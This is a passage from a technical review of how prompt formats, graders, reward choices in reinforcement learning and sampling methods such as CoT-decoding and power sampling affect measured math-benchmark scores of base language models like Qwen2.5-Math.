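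The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, hardly changed. Perhaps the template mainly interferes with mathematics, where the model had seen many bare questions with answers. Or the score may have had little room to fall, because guessing among four options would already score 25%.

Qwen2.5 models sometimes do better with a template than without one. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) compared formats on a multilingual version of MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An instruction template gave the best overall accuracy and most reliably kept the models' responses in the right language. Alibaba's mathematical data was mostly English and Chinese, so a bare question in another language may have resembled the training text less closely.

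Researchers may also accept a lower score for practical reasons. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) used a template with Qwen2.5 base models, even though they expected the models to do best without one. They wanted the models to produce an end-of-response token and the results to be comparable with earlier studies.

### What "base model" still means

Qwen2.5-Math is a base model in the sense that Alibaba released it without separately training it to follow instructions. But its pretraining data includes text generated by an instruction-tuned model, so it has learned indirectly from instruction tuning.

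Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller collection of high-quality text, often mathematics or code. This text can include long reasoning traces, such as those in Olmo-3-7B's data that open with "Okay". For both Olmo and Qwen, the most effective format seems to be the one that most resembles the solutions in the training data.

Chan and colleagues accept that the line between base and instruction-tuned models is blurred. They cite a 2025 study by Akter and colleagues, which found that adding questions with reasoning and correct answers to pretraining data improved base models, and the improvement lasted through later training. Chan and colleagues still defend the distinction, arguing that pretraining data doesn't deliberately exclude wrong answers and bad reasoning, whereas post-training data contains only examples chosen as correct and helpful.

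That argument is weaker for Qwen2.5-Math than for a model trained on raw web text. Yang and colleagues used a language model to score documents for quality and favoured those with high scores, and they intended their synthetic pairs to be correct. The data surely still contains mistakes, but much of it was selected for the same qualities as post-training data.

The term "base" is also starting to include models that already write long reasoning traces, which aren't base models in the sense used here. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, use it for the released models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that they fine-tuned to reason in Greek. When comparing scores, a description of the training data is more informative than the label, and the answering rate without a template is an easy additional check. Liu and colleagues called DeepSeek-V3-Base "a nearly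 pure base model" because its rate was low.

### Format effects in other models

Researchers had measured large format effects before Qwen2.5. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of few-shot prompts without changing their meaning. For LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between the best and worst formats reached 76 percentage points. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

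How well a format worked for one model also only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so using one arbitrary format for every model doesn't make a comparison fair. The Qwen2.5 and Llama answering rates show this clearly, though those formats also differed in the response they called for.

Smaller effects can also matter if they change a conclusion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their Greek fine-tunes scored 3.0 points lower than the original models on commonsense questions. All 12 fine-tunes scored lower, and it looked as if the training had made the models forget something. But when they asked the same 300 questions with a prompt that allowed only a letter as the answer, the fine-tunes scored 1.7 points higher than the originals.

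Neither number is large. Three points on 300 questions is nine questions, and in another of their experiments, repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the average score by as much as 7.7 points. They still withdrew the claim about forgetting because of the reversal, since the deficit appeared only when the models reasoned at length. The letter-only prompt isn't a neutral test either. On logic questions with three possible answers, it lowered an original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

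### Telling the causes apart

A format can lower a score in three ways. The model may not attempt an answer, it may write a worse solution, or it may write a correct answer that the grader can't read. If one ignores wrong answers that the grader accepts by mistake, the score is a product:

score = a × c × r

Here a is the share of responses that attempt the question, c is the share of those attempts that reach the correct answer, and r is the share of those correct answers that the grader recognises. A model could score 30% by attempting 30% of the questions and getting them all right, or by attempting all of them and getting 30% right.

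DeepSeek-V3-Base without a template has a low a. Olmo-3-7B's wrong answer of 1,002 to the music problem is a failure of c.

Failures of r can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for a final line with the chosen letter, but their first grader took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. A model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong could be marked wrong. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model, whose responses were shorter, a false advantage of 29.8 points. Their grader also misread Greek numbers, which use a full stop to separate thousands, so it took 114.200 as 114.2 instead of 114,200.

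Hu and colleagues had a similar problem with DAPO-32B, which was trained by RL to put its final answer after "Answer:". Their evaluation program looked first for a boxed answer, so they changed it to look after "Answer:" for that model.

Correcting for r by excluding responses that don't follow the requested format can make a model look better than it is, because the model may fail to follow the format more often on hard problems. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried this correction with an early Greek fine-tune of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model scored 74.6% overall on mathematics questions, but left out the requested answer line in 34.9% of its responses. It scored 92.2% on the responses that had the line, which implies a score of roughly 42% on the rest, where the grader had to search the text for an answer. Grading failures probably explain part of that gap, but the problems may also have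 been harder.

A better experiment would use the same questions in every format and save all the responses:

1. A person or another model marks whether each response attempts the question, without knowing which format produced it. This gives a.
2. A more careful grader rereads the saved responses and accepts a correct final answer wherever it appears. The text hasn't changed, so any rise in the score comes from the grading. This gives r.
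3. The researcher compares the formats on questions that the model attempted in both, using the careful grades. The difference that remains is in the solutions, and comparing the same questions prevents one format from looking better because it only drew attempts at easy ones.

The 7B model seems more likely to have scored 0% with the R1 template because it didn't attempt the problems or write readable answers than because its solutions got worse. MATH500 includes many easy problems, and the same model solved 69% of the set without a template, so worse solutions would probably still have left some correct answers. The grader alone probably doesn't explain the zero, because the 1.5B model scored 21.2% with the same template.

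If the first step showed that the 7B model wasn't attempting the problems, a further test could show whether the template only affects how a response begins. The researcher would keep the R1 template but begin the response with the first sentence of a solution the model had written without the template. If the model then finished the solution correctly, the template would have prevented it from starting a solution but not from completing one.

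## Reinforcement learning gains measured against badly prompted base models

In May 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH500 score rose by 15.8 points. The score rose by 24.6 points when they rewarded correct answers, and by 19.8 when they rewarded any response with a boxed answer, right or wrong. These figures come from *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the researchers.

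The full paper, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), followed a few weeks later. It reported gains of 21.4 points from random rewards, 29.1 from rewarding correct answers and 13.8 from rewarding boxed answers. The untrained model scored 49.4% with Alibaba's default system prompt, but Liu and colleagues had already got 69.0% from it by giving it only the problem. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, so deleting the prompt might have achieved nearly as much.

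### How a random reward can change a model

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group-based form of RL described earlier. It gives response i in a group an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, either 1 or 0. Training makes the response's tokens more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative.

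A high share of correct answers would not explain why random rewards help. As Shao and colleagues point out, if most of the model's answers are right, most of the penalised answers are right too. A coin-flip reward is as likely to produce a positive advantage as a negative one, so the two should cancel out on average.

Clipping keeps them from canceling out exactly. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of responses, and clipping limits how far those updates can move a token's probability. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and let ε be a small number such as 0.2.

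- While ρ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, positive and negative advantages both count, and random ones cancel out.
- Above 1 + ε, only negative advantages still count, so random rewards push the probability back down on average.
- Below 1 − ε, only positive advantages still count, so random rewards push it back up.

Wu and colleagues give an example with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push its probability back from both. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards can therefore raise this token's probability after a fall but never lower it after a rise. Over many batches, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

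Whether this helps depends on how the model already tends to respond. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 responses, even though it could not run the code and generated the output itself. Of those responses, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training on random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%. If both kinds of response had kept their original accuracy, this shift would have raised the score by about ten points, roughly half of the gain. The estimate is rough because the questions the model first answered without code may have been harder.

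A prompt can produce the same shift. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%, a gain of 15.0 points, or 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model was less accurate when it wrote code. Random rewards also mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo2 models, and made some worse.

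The evidence that clipping causes the gains is mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably, but some runs still improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one random seed and made it worse with another. RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that don't use clipping, left its performance about the same. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start.

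Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect was too small to explain the gains. They propose that random rewards do less damage to strong models because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They also report gains for Llama models and for QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Their account explains why this training might not make a strong model worse, but it explains less clearly why the model would improve.

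### The critique of seven papers

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers in 2025, including *Spurious Rewards* and three that rewarded models for their own confidence. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with Alibaba's official figure or a standardised retest. *Spurious Rewards* reported about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, while the retest gave 64.3%.

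They suspected the prompt format, the way graders extracted answers, the sampling temperature and the limit on response length. They added that a few solved examples in the prompt could have helped the untrained models follow the format. In quite a few cases, they said, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly.

The elicitation gap defined earlier shows what is at stake. Let B be the base model, T the trained model and e₀ the prompt and settings of the paper's own test. Let best(M) be the highest score anyone has got from model M. Then

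S(T, e₀) − S(B, e₀) = [best(T) − best(B)] + [gap(B) − gap(T)]

The left side is the gain the paper reports. The first bracket is the improvement in the best available score, and the second is the part of the gain that comes from testing the base model under worse conditions than the trained model.

A reader of the critique objected that the base and trained models hadn't been given the same test. A better test might add 15 points to both, in which case the reported gain would be real. The reader also found the 49% score believable, because Alibaba had reported only 55.4% with four worked examples. The critics replied that Alibaba's figure was for the full MATH set, not the 500-problem selection. They agreed that it would be better to retest every model, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights hadn't been released.

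They mainly argued that a gain from RL is weak evidence of better reasoning if a change of settings can produce a similar gain. The reader concluded that the papers hadn't supported their claims, but not that the claims were false, which seems right given that the evidence was a comparison of published scores.

### Testing both models the same way

The standardised retest came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025). Prabhu was one of its senior authors, so the critique relied partly on his own earlier work. Unlike the critique, it ran base and trained models on the same software with the same grader, and tuned the sampling settings for each model. These are some of its results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

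| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (RL) | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR (RL) | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero (RL) | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

These results suggest that the poor test mostly held back the base model, which helps to answer the reader's objection. Shao and colleagues' model trained on correct answers scored 78.5%, within the range of the three RL models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' test, but the base model scored about 15 points lower in Shao and colleagues' test than in Hochlehnert and colleagues'. The comparison is indirect because the trained models differ. In the better test, RL with correct rewards raised scores by 12 to 15 points, about half of the original 29.1. Hochlehnert and colleagues didn't retest a model trained on random rewards, so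 the size of that gain is still uncertain.

None of the three RL models clearly improved on the 2025 AIME. The largest gain was 2.0 points, less than the 3.9-point standard deviation in the base model's score between runs. But Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 0.0% to 15.7% on the same contest and from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH500. Better formatting is unlikely to explain gains this large, although the base model failed all 300 of its AIME attempts, which may mean that it had the wrong prompt.

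Small tests make such comparisons unreliable even with a good prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each, changing nothing else, and found that scores on AIME (30 problems) and AMC (40 problems) varied by 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens from sampling, moved them by up to 8. Running the same test on different computer clusters moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points.

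Some published gains were no larger than this. The OpenRS models, which started from a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a reasoning model's solutions, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them, using ten seeds for the smallest test sets, and found no statistically significant improvement. They recommend at least ten runs for a test as small as AIME.

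### One training problem, and a reward for format alone

If RL mostly corrects how a model responds, it shouldn't need many training problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, almost as high as the 73.6% it reached with 1,209 problems. The base model could already do nearly all of the problem, and the answer key was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of about 12.7).

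They also tried rewarding the model whenever a program could extract a final answer, whether or not it was correct. Training this way on the 1,209 problems raised the score to 65.0%. So rewarding format alone produced 29.0 of the 37.6 points that RL gained by rewarding correct answers.

The base model produced few correct answers, boxed or unboxed. Wang, Yang and colleagues had a second model look for a correct answer anywhere in each response, and it estimated the base model's accuracy at 35.8%, almost the same as the ordinary grader's figure.

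One likely reason is repetition. About 40% of the 1.5B model's MATH500 responses, and 20% of the 7B model's, ended in repetition and so may never have reached a final answer. Rewarding any readable answer discourages this, and some of the solutions the model then finishes will be right. Under the earlier breakdown of what causes low scores, the improvement therefore came from better solutions, even though the reward concerned only their format.

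A solved example in the prompt had a similar effect on the 7B model. Adding the sail problem and the model's own solution to the prompt raised its MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% without RL. RL on the same problem raised the score to 79.2%, a gain of 28.2 points over the original prompt but only 3.8 over the prompt with the example. For the 1.5B model, the example raised the score only to 59.0%, 13.8 points below its score after RL.

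Finding that example required training, however. The researchers first ran RL on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during the run. With Alibaba's four standard examples, the 7B model reached only 59.2%. The original weights could reach 75.4% with the right prompt, but someone without access to the RL run might not have found that prompt.

### Memorised answers as a rival explanation

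Wu and colleagues think random rewards work on Qwen because it has memorised the test problems. In their July 2025 completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 39.2% of the MATH500 problems from the first 40%. Given the first 60%, it completed a fifth of the 2024 AIME problems but none of the 2025 problems.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points. On the 2025 contest, rewards based on anything other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

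To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new 5-step and 10-step arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained the 7B model on them. Rewarding correct answers improved it steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that memorisation, not mathematical strength, explains the earlier results.

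Besides being new, the experiment's problems were long calculations with fractions and decimals, unlike the varied questions in MATH500. Its reward depended on how close the answer was instead of being 1 or 0. Either difference might also explain why random rewards failed.

Memorisation also can't easily explain the whole elicitation gap. When given the first 60% of each problem in Minerva Math, a set of 272 university science problems, the 7B model could complete the text of only one. Yet the worked sail problem raised the model's score on the set from 11.0% to 30.1%.

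More recent work has found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training. They trained both on the same responses and random rewards. When the responses came from the pretraining version, the mid-training version gained 4.5 points on average and the pretraining version gained 0.6. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because the random rewards went to the same wrong answers in both cases.

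The average is misleading, however, because one of the 16 runs accounts for nearly all of the total gain. In that run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other fifteen runs improved by less than half a point on average. Random rewards are therefore a poor way to train this model, but the one success suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model had no maths problems to learn from in either case, so the instruction probably brought out an ability the model already had. Trying many prompts on the untrained checkpoint would show whether reaching 68.5% required training.

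*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It examines several odd claims about RL, including that one training example is enough and that rewards needn't be accurate. Many held only when the base model already had a high pass@k on the task. Ordinary RL with correct rewards also worked on harder tasks.

A high pass@k can come from memorised answers or real skill, so it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

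### Whether the base model catches up

A trained model may outperform even a well-prompted base model because it solves problems that the base model can't, or because it succeeds more often on problems that both can solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases by sampling up to hundreds of responses to each problem.

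The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one response per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of responses. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some others.

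A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

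With hundreds of attempts, a model can solve some problems by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 12% of the problems at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. This shows that the base model's successes weren't all guesses, but six problems are too few to show that it can solve more than the trained model.

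The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. However, the starting models there were already fine-tuned, so the results are weaker evidence about base models.

The comparison also depends on k, the number of attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, but they consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested only up to k = 10 and saw no consistent loss of variety in RL-trained models. But one of their models, DeepScaleR, was 9.0 points ahead of its starting model on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and only 0.2 ahead with ten. That fits Yue and colleagues' account, and ten attempts would be too few to show the base model overtaking the trained one.

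A correct solution among 256 is of little use to someone who can't check the answers. RL that makes correct solutions the usual response is valuable even if it adds no new ability, although some researchers report sampling methods that match RL without any training.

In Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@256 fell as training continued, so longer training wouldn't obviously change the result. But Interconnects argues that academic experiments use far less computing power than the leading laboratories do, and that RL has taught programs to play Go and chess better than any human. Findings from small open models in 2025 can't rule out that larger RL runs teach new skills.

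Some evidence also suggests that RL can give small models new abilities. On their generated arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the base model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Beating the best of 16 attempts is much easier than beating the best of 256, but memorisation can't explain the result. *Mirage or Method?* also found that ordinary RL still works where the base model's pass@k is low, which again suggests new abilities.

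In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the gains from reinforcement learning still depended heavily on the starting model. Two OLMo checkpoints each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but in their best runs with correct rewards, the earlier one reached 8.5% and the later one 55%. The later checkpoint had evidently learned something in training that its initial score didn't reflect.

### What a fair baseline holds fixed

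Before crediting a gain to training, a researcher should test the base and trained models on the same problems, with the same grader, response limit and number of attempts. The two models may need different prompts, because RL adapts a model to the template used in training, and using that template for both favours the trained model. It's fairer to try the same set of prompts on both, including the problem alone and the problem with worked examples, and to choose the best prompt for each model using problems that aren't in the test.

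Testing one trained model repeatedly doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Averaging a thousand responses from Mao and colleagues' luckiest model would give a precise score of about 80%, but that score would be very misleading about what random rewards usually do. Papers should report several training runs and include the failed runs in the average.

A claim that the model learned from correct answers also needs a control run with the same training but a less informative reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 65.0% when trained with a format reward and 73.6% with correct rewards, so knowing which answers were right contributed 8.6 points of the 37.6-point gain. Some of the test problems should be newer than the base model. A claim that training added a new ability also needs a comparison of pass@k at large k, and someone should check the solutions to the hardest problems.

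Even one of these changes can make a large difference. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the 7B model on the sail problem, its average across six mathematics tests rose from 22.4% to 40.2%. Putting the solved problem in the prompt, without training, raised the average to 37.4%, which is 2.8 points below the trained model. The 1.5B model averaged 25.5% with the solved problem in the prompt and 35.0% after training, a difference of 9.5 points.

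## Changing how the next words are sampled

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 49.8% to 62.8%, with the same prompt and weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used that result as the baseline for power sampling, a more elaborate method that reached 70.6%. The same model scored 74.0% after RL.

If a change in sampling can come this close to RL, some of what looks like a missing ability in a base model is due to the sampling method. These methods need no solved examples or answer key. They use the model's probabilities to find its good responses, so they depend on the model giving higher probabilities to correct text.

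### Ten first tokens

An early method of this kind changed only the first token of the response. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave base models questions in the bare form "Q: … A:". Greedy decoding usually produced an answer with no reasoning steps. When they made the model start with one of its less likely first tokens, it often wrote out the steps.

Their method, CoT-decoding, has four steps:

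1. The program takes the ten most probable first tokens.
2. It continues each one with greedy decoding, which gives ten responses.
3. It finds the final answer in each response, for instance the last number, and measures how confident the model was while writing it.
4. It returns the response with the most confident answer.

The measure of confidence is the margin between the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

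Δ = (1/n) × Σ [p₁(t) − p₂(t)]

Here p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the highest and second-highest probabilities at the t-th answer token.

This example uses the music problem, with invented probabilities and answers two tokens long. In a response containing only the answer 1,002, the top two probabilities might be 0.31 and 0.27 for the first token and 0.45 and 0.33 for the second. The margins are 0.04 and 0.12, so Δ is 0.08. In a response that includes the step that a third of the school is 417 students, the top two probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.01 for the first answer token and 0.99 and 0.01 for the second. Δ is then 0.97, and the program returns 1,251.

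A majority vote could easily get this wrong, because several of the ten responses may be quick guesses that agree. Wang and Zhou also tried adding the margins of all responses that gave the same answer, which made the results more stable. Three guesses of 1,002, each with a margin of 0.08, would total only 0.24.

In one example, the task is to find the price of 16 glasses when each costs $5 but every second one costs 60% of that. Google's PaLM-2 Large, a base model, answered $60 under greedy decoding, with a margin of 0.029. When decoding started from its tenth most likely first token, the model worked through the discount and reached the correct $64, with a margin of 0.994. The response with the highest margin contained worked steps for 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions.

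Wang and Zhou compared the margin with other ways of choosing among the ten responses. The second task in this table is to say whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, so guessing would score about 50%.

| How PaLM-2 Large's response was chosen | GSM8K, first 100 (%) | Birth year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one response | 44 | 57 |
| Most probable of ten | 37 | 55 |
| Most probable of ten, averaged per token | 51 | 57 |
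| Highest answer margin of ten | 72 | 95 |

Choosing the most probable response did worse than not searching at all. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a short guess tends to be more probable than a long solution. Averaging per token corrects for length, but it still mostly measures how predictable the wording is. The margin, by contrast, is measured only on the answer.

On GSM8K as a whole, CoT-decoding raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 9.9% under greedy decoding to 25.1%, and PaLM-2 Large's from 34.8% to 63.2%. A majority vote over ten randomly sampled responses reached only 12.9% for Mistral-7B and 40.6% for PaLM-2 Large, because most random samples also started with a direct answer. The instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8%.

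The phrase "without prompting" in the title slightly overstates the result, because the models still needed the "Q: … A:" format and the program has to know what an answer looks like. Wang and Zhou also found few worked solutions among the ten responses on complicated artificial tasks, where they think solved examples do teach the procedure. On ordinary word problems, worked solutions did appear, starting from first tokens a few ranks down the list. CoT-decoding searches for a good opening on every question, whereas the "Okay" opening for Olmo-3-7B is a single opening that works on most questions.

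### Sharpening whole responses

Power sampling doesn't look for an answer inside the response. It defines a new probability for every complete response by raising the model's own probability to a power α and rescaling:

π(o | q) = p(o | q)^α / Z

Z is the sum of p(o | q)^α over all possible responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Karan and Du used α = 4, so a response that is twice as likely as another under the model is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely under π.

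A temperature of 0.25 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but one token at a time, rescaling after each. The two procedures can favour opposite responses. Suppose the model begins with "Half" 40% of the time and can then continue in only one way. It begins with "Let" the other 60% of the time and then has three equally likely continuations, so each of those three responses has a probability of 20%.

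| Response | Model | Temperature 0.25 | Power, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Half …" | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| "Let …", each of three | 20% | 28% | 5% |

Sampling at low temperature usually produces "Let" as the first word, because the exponent applies to the first word's probability and 0.6⁴ is larger than 0.4⁴. The power distribution applies the exponent to the probability of the whole response instead. A response beginning with "Half" then has weight 0.4⁴, compared with 0.2⁴ for one beginning with "Let", so sampling usually produces "Half".

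Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, because a wrong step often looks plausible when the model takes it but leads only to unlikely continuations. But in the same example, if the "Half" response is wrong and the three "Let" responses are right, the power distribution is correct only 16% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary sampling. Whether sharpening helps depends on which kind of case is more common.

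### Rewriting the response

Nobody can compute Z, because it covers every possible response. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, in which Z cancels. Their program builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. It drafts the next block at a temperature of 0.25.
2. It picks a random position anywhere in the response so far, deletes everything from there on and writes a new ending.
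3. It accepts the new ending with probability A, and otherwise restores the old one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, then moves on to the next block.

The acceptance probability is

A = min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]⁴ × q(old) / q(new))

where p is the model's probability for the response and q is the probability of writing that ending at the low temperature. The second factor is there because low-temperature drafts already favour likely text, and without it the program would count that preference twice. Suppose the new response is twice as likely under the model, and the program was ten times as likely to write the new ending as the old one. Then 2⁴ / 10 = 1.6, and the program always accepts. For the opposite change the ratio is 1 / 1.6, so it accepts 62.5% of the time. The program can therefore move to a less likely response, which helps it leave a poor solution.

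With enough rewrites, the results would follow the power distribution exactly. Ten per block is far too few to guarantee that, but even two raised scores by 3 to 4 points over none, and going from two to ten added up to another 3 to 4 points.

Karan and Du calculate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for the average MATH500 response, which is 679 tokens long. They compare this to the compute needed for one round of RL training over the same number of problems. However, RL training is done once, while power sampling needs the extra tokens for every question.

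### Scores against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models trained by GRPO on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. These are the scores for the two base models, in percent:

| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
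| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score 28.9 points above what the base model scored at temperature 1. Power sampling recovered 25.2 of those points, or 87%, but lowering the temperature recovered 19.4 without extra compute. Power sampling recovered 5.8 of the remaining 9.5 points.

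Power sampling beat RL on programming, but the RL models were easier to beat there because they had trained only on mathematics. The margin was widest for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which isn't a base model. It scored 73.2% on HumanEval with power sampling and 13.4% after RL, but part of that gap arose because RL had lowered the model's score from 21.3%.

The sampler also preserved more variety in the model's answers than RL did. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than the RL model's for every k above 1, which matters in the dispute over whether RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

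### Faster samplers

Rewriting is slow because each rewrite has to finish before the next can start. Several papers in 2026 kept the power distribution as the target but proposed quicker ways to approximate it. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) samples a few possible continuations to judge where a choice leads, instead of rewriting. It runs 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than standard decoding and up to 10 times faster than the original rewriting method.

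*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 responses in parallel at a temperature of 0.25. Each response has a weight, which the program multiplies at every token by the sum of the fourth powers of the next-token probabilities. If one token has probability 1, the sum is 1 and the weight doesn't change. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the sum is 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. Responses that pass through many uncertain points therefore lose weight. Every 64 tokens, if a few responses hold most of the weight, the program copies them and drops those with little weight.

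Power-SMC matched or beat the original sampler on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and all three exceptions were on GPQA. Only half of the combinations involve base models. Power-SMC was also 7 to 40 times faster than the original. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it took 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28.3 times for the original. Power-SMC saves time because a graphics processor can handle 64 responses at once, but it still computes about 64 tokens for each one it returns.

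Azizi and colleagues' results also cast doubt on Karan and Du's programming scores. They measured 64.0% on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling, about twice Karan and Du's 32.9% and slightly more than the 62.2% Karan and Du got from power sampling. Both ordinary-sampling scores are for the same weights, so a gap that large probably comes from the prompt or the grader.

Two other groups kept the rewriting but chose more carefully where to cut. Suppose a 600-token solution settles on its method in the first 20 tokens. A random cut lands there only once in 30 tries, and the other 29 change details of the same approach. To find the important positions, both groups used entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

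h = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and h is zero when the model is certain.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, cut where entropy has just jumped. They first checked that such jumps mark real choices. For each MATH500 problem, they rewrote one solution 16 times from each of several positions. The number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of rewrites for the positions with the largest jumps, compared with 47% for those with the smallest. Cutting at jumps instead of at random raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 67.4% to 71.9%, but raised Qwen3-8B-Base's only from 79.5% to 80.2%.

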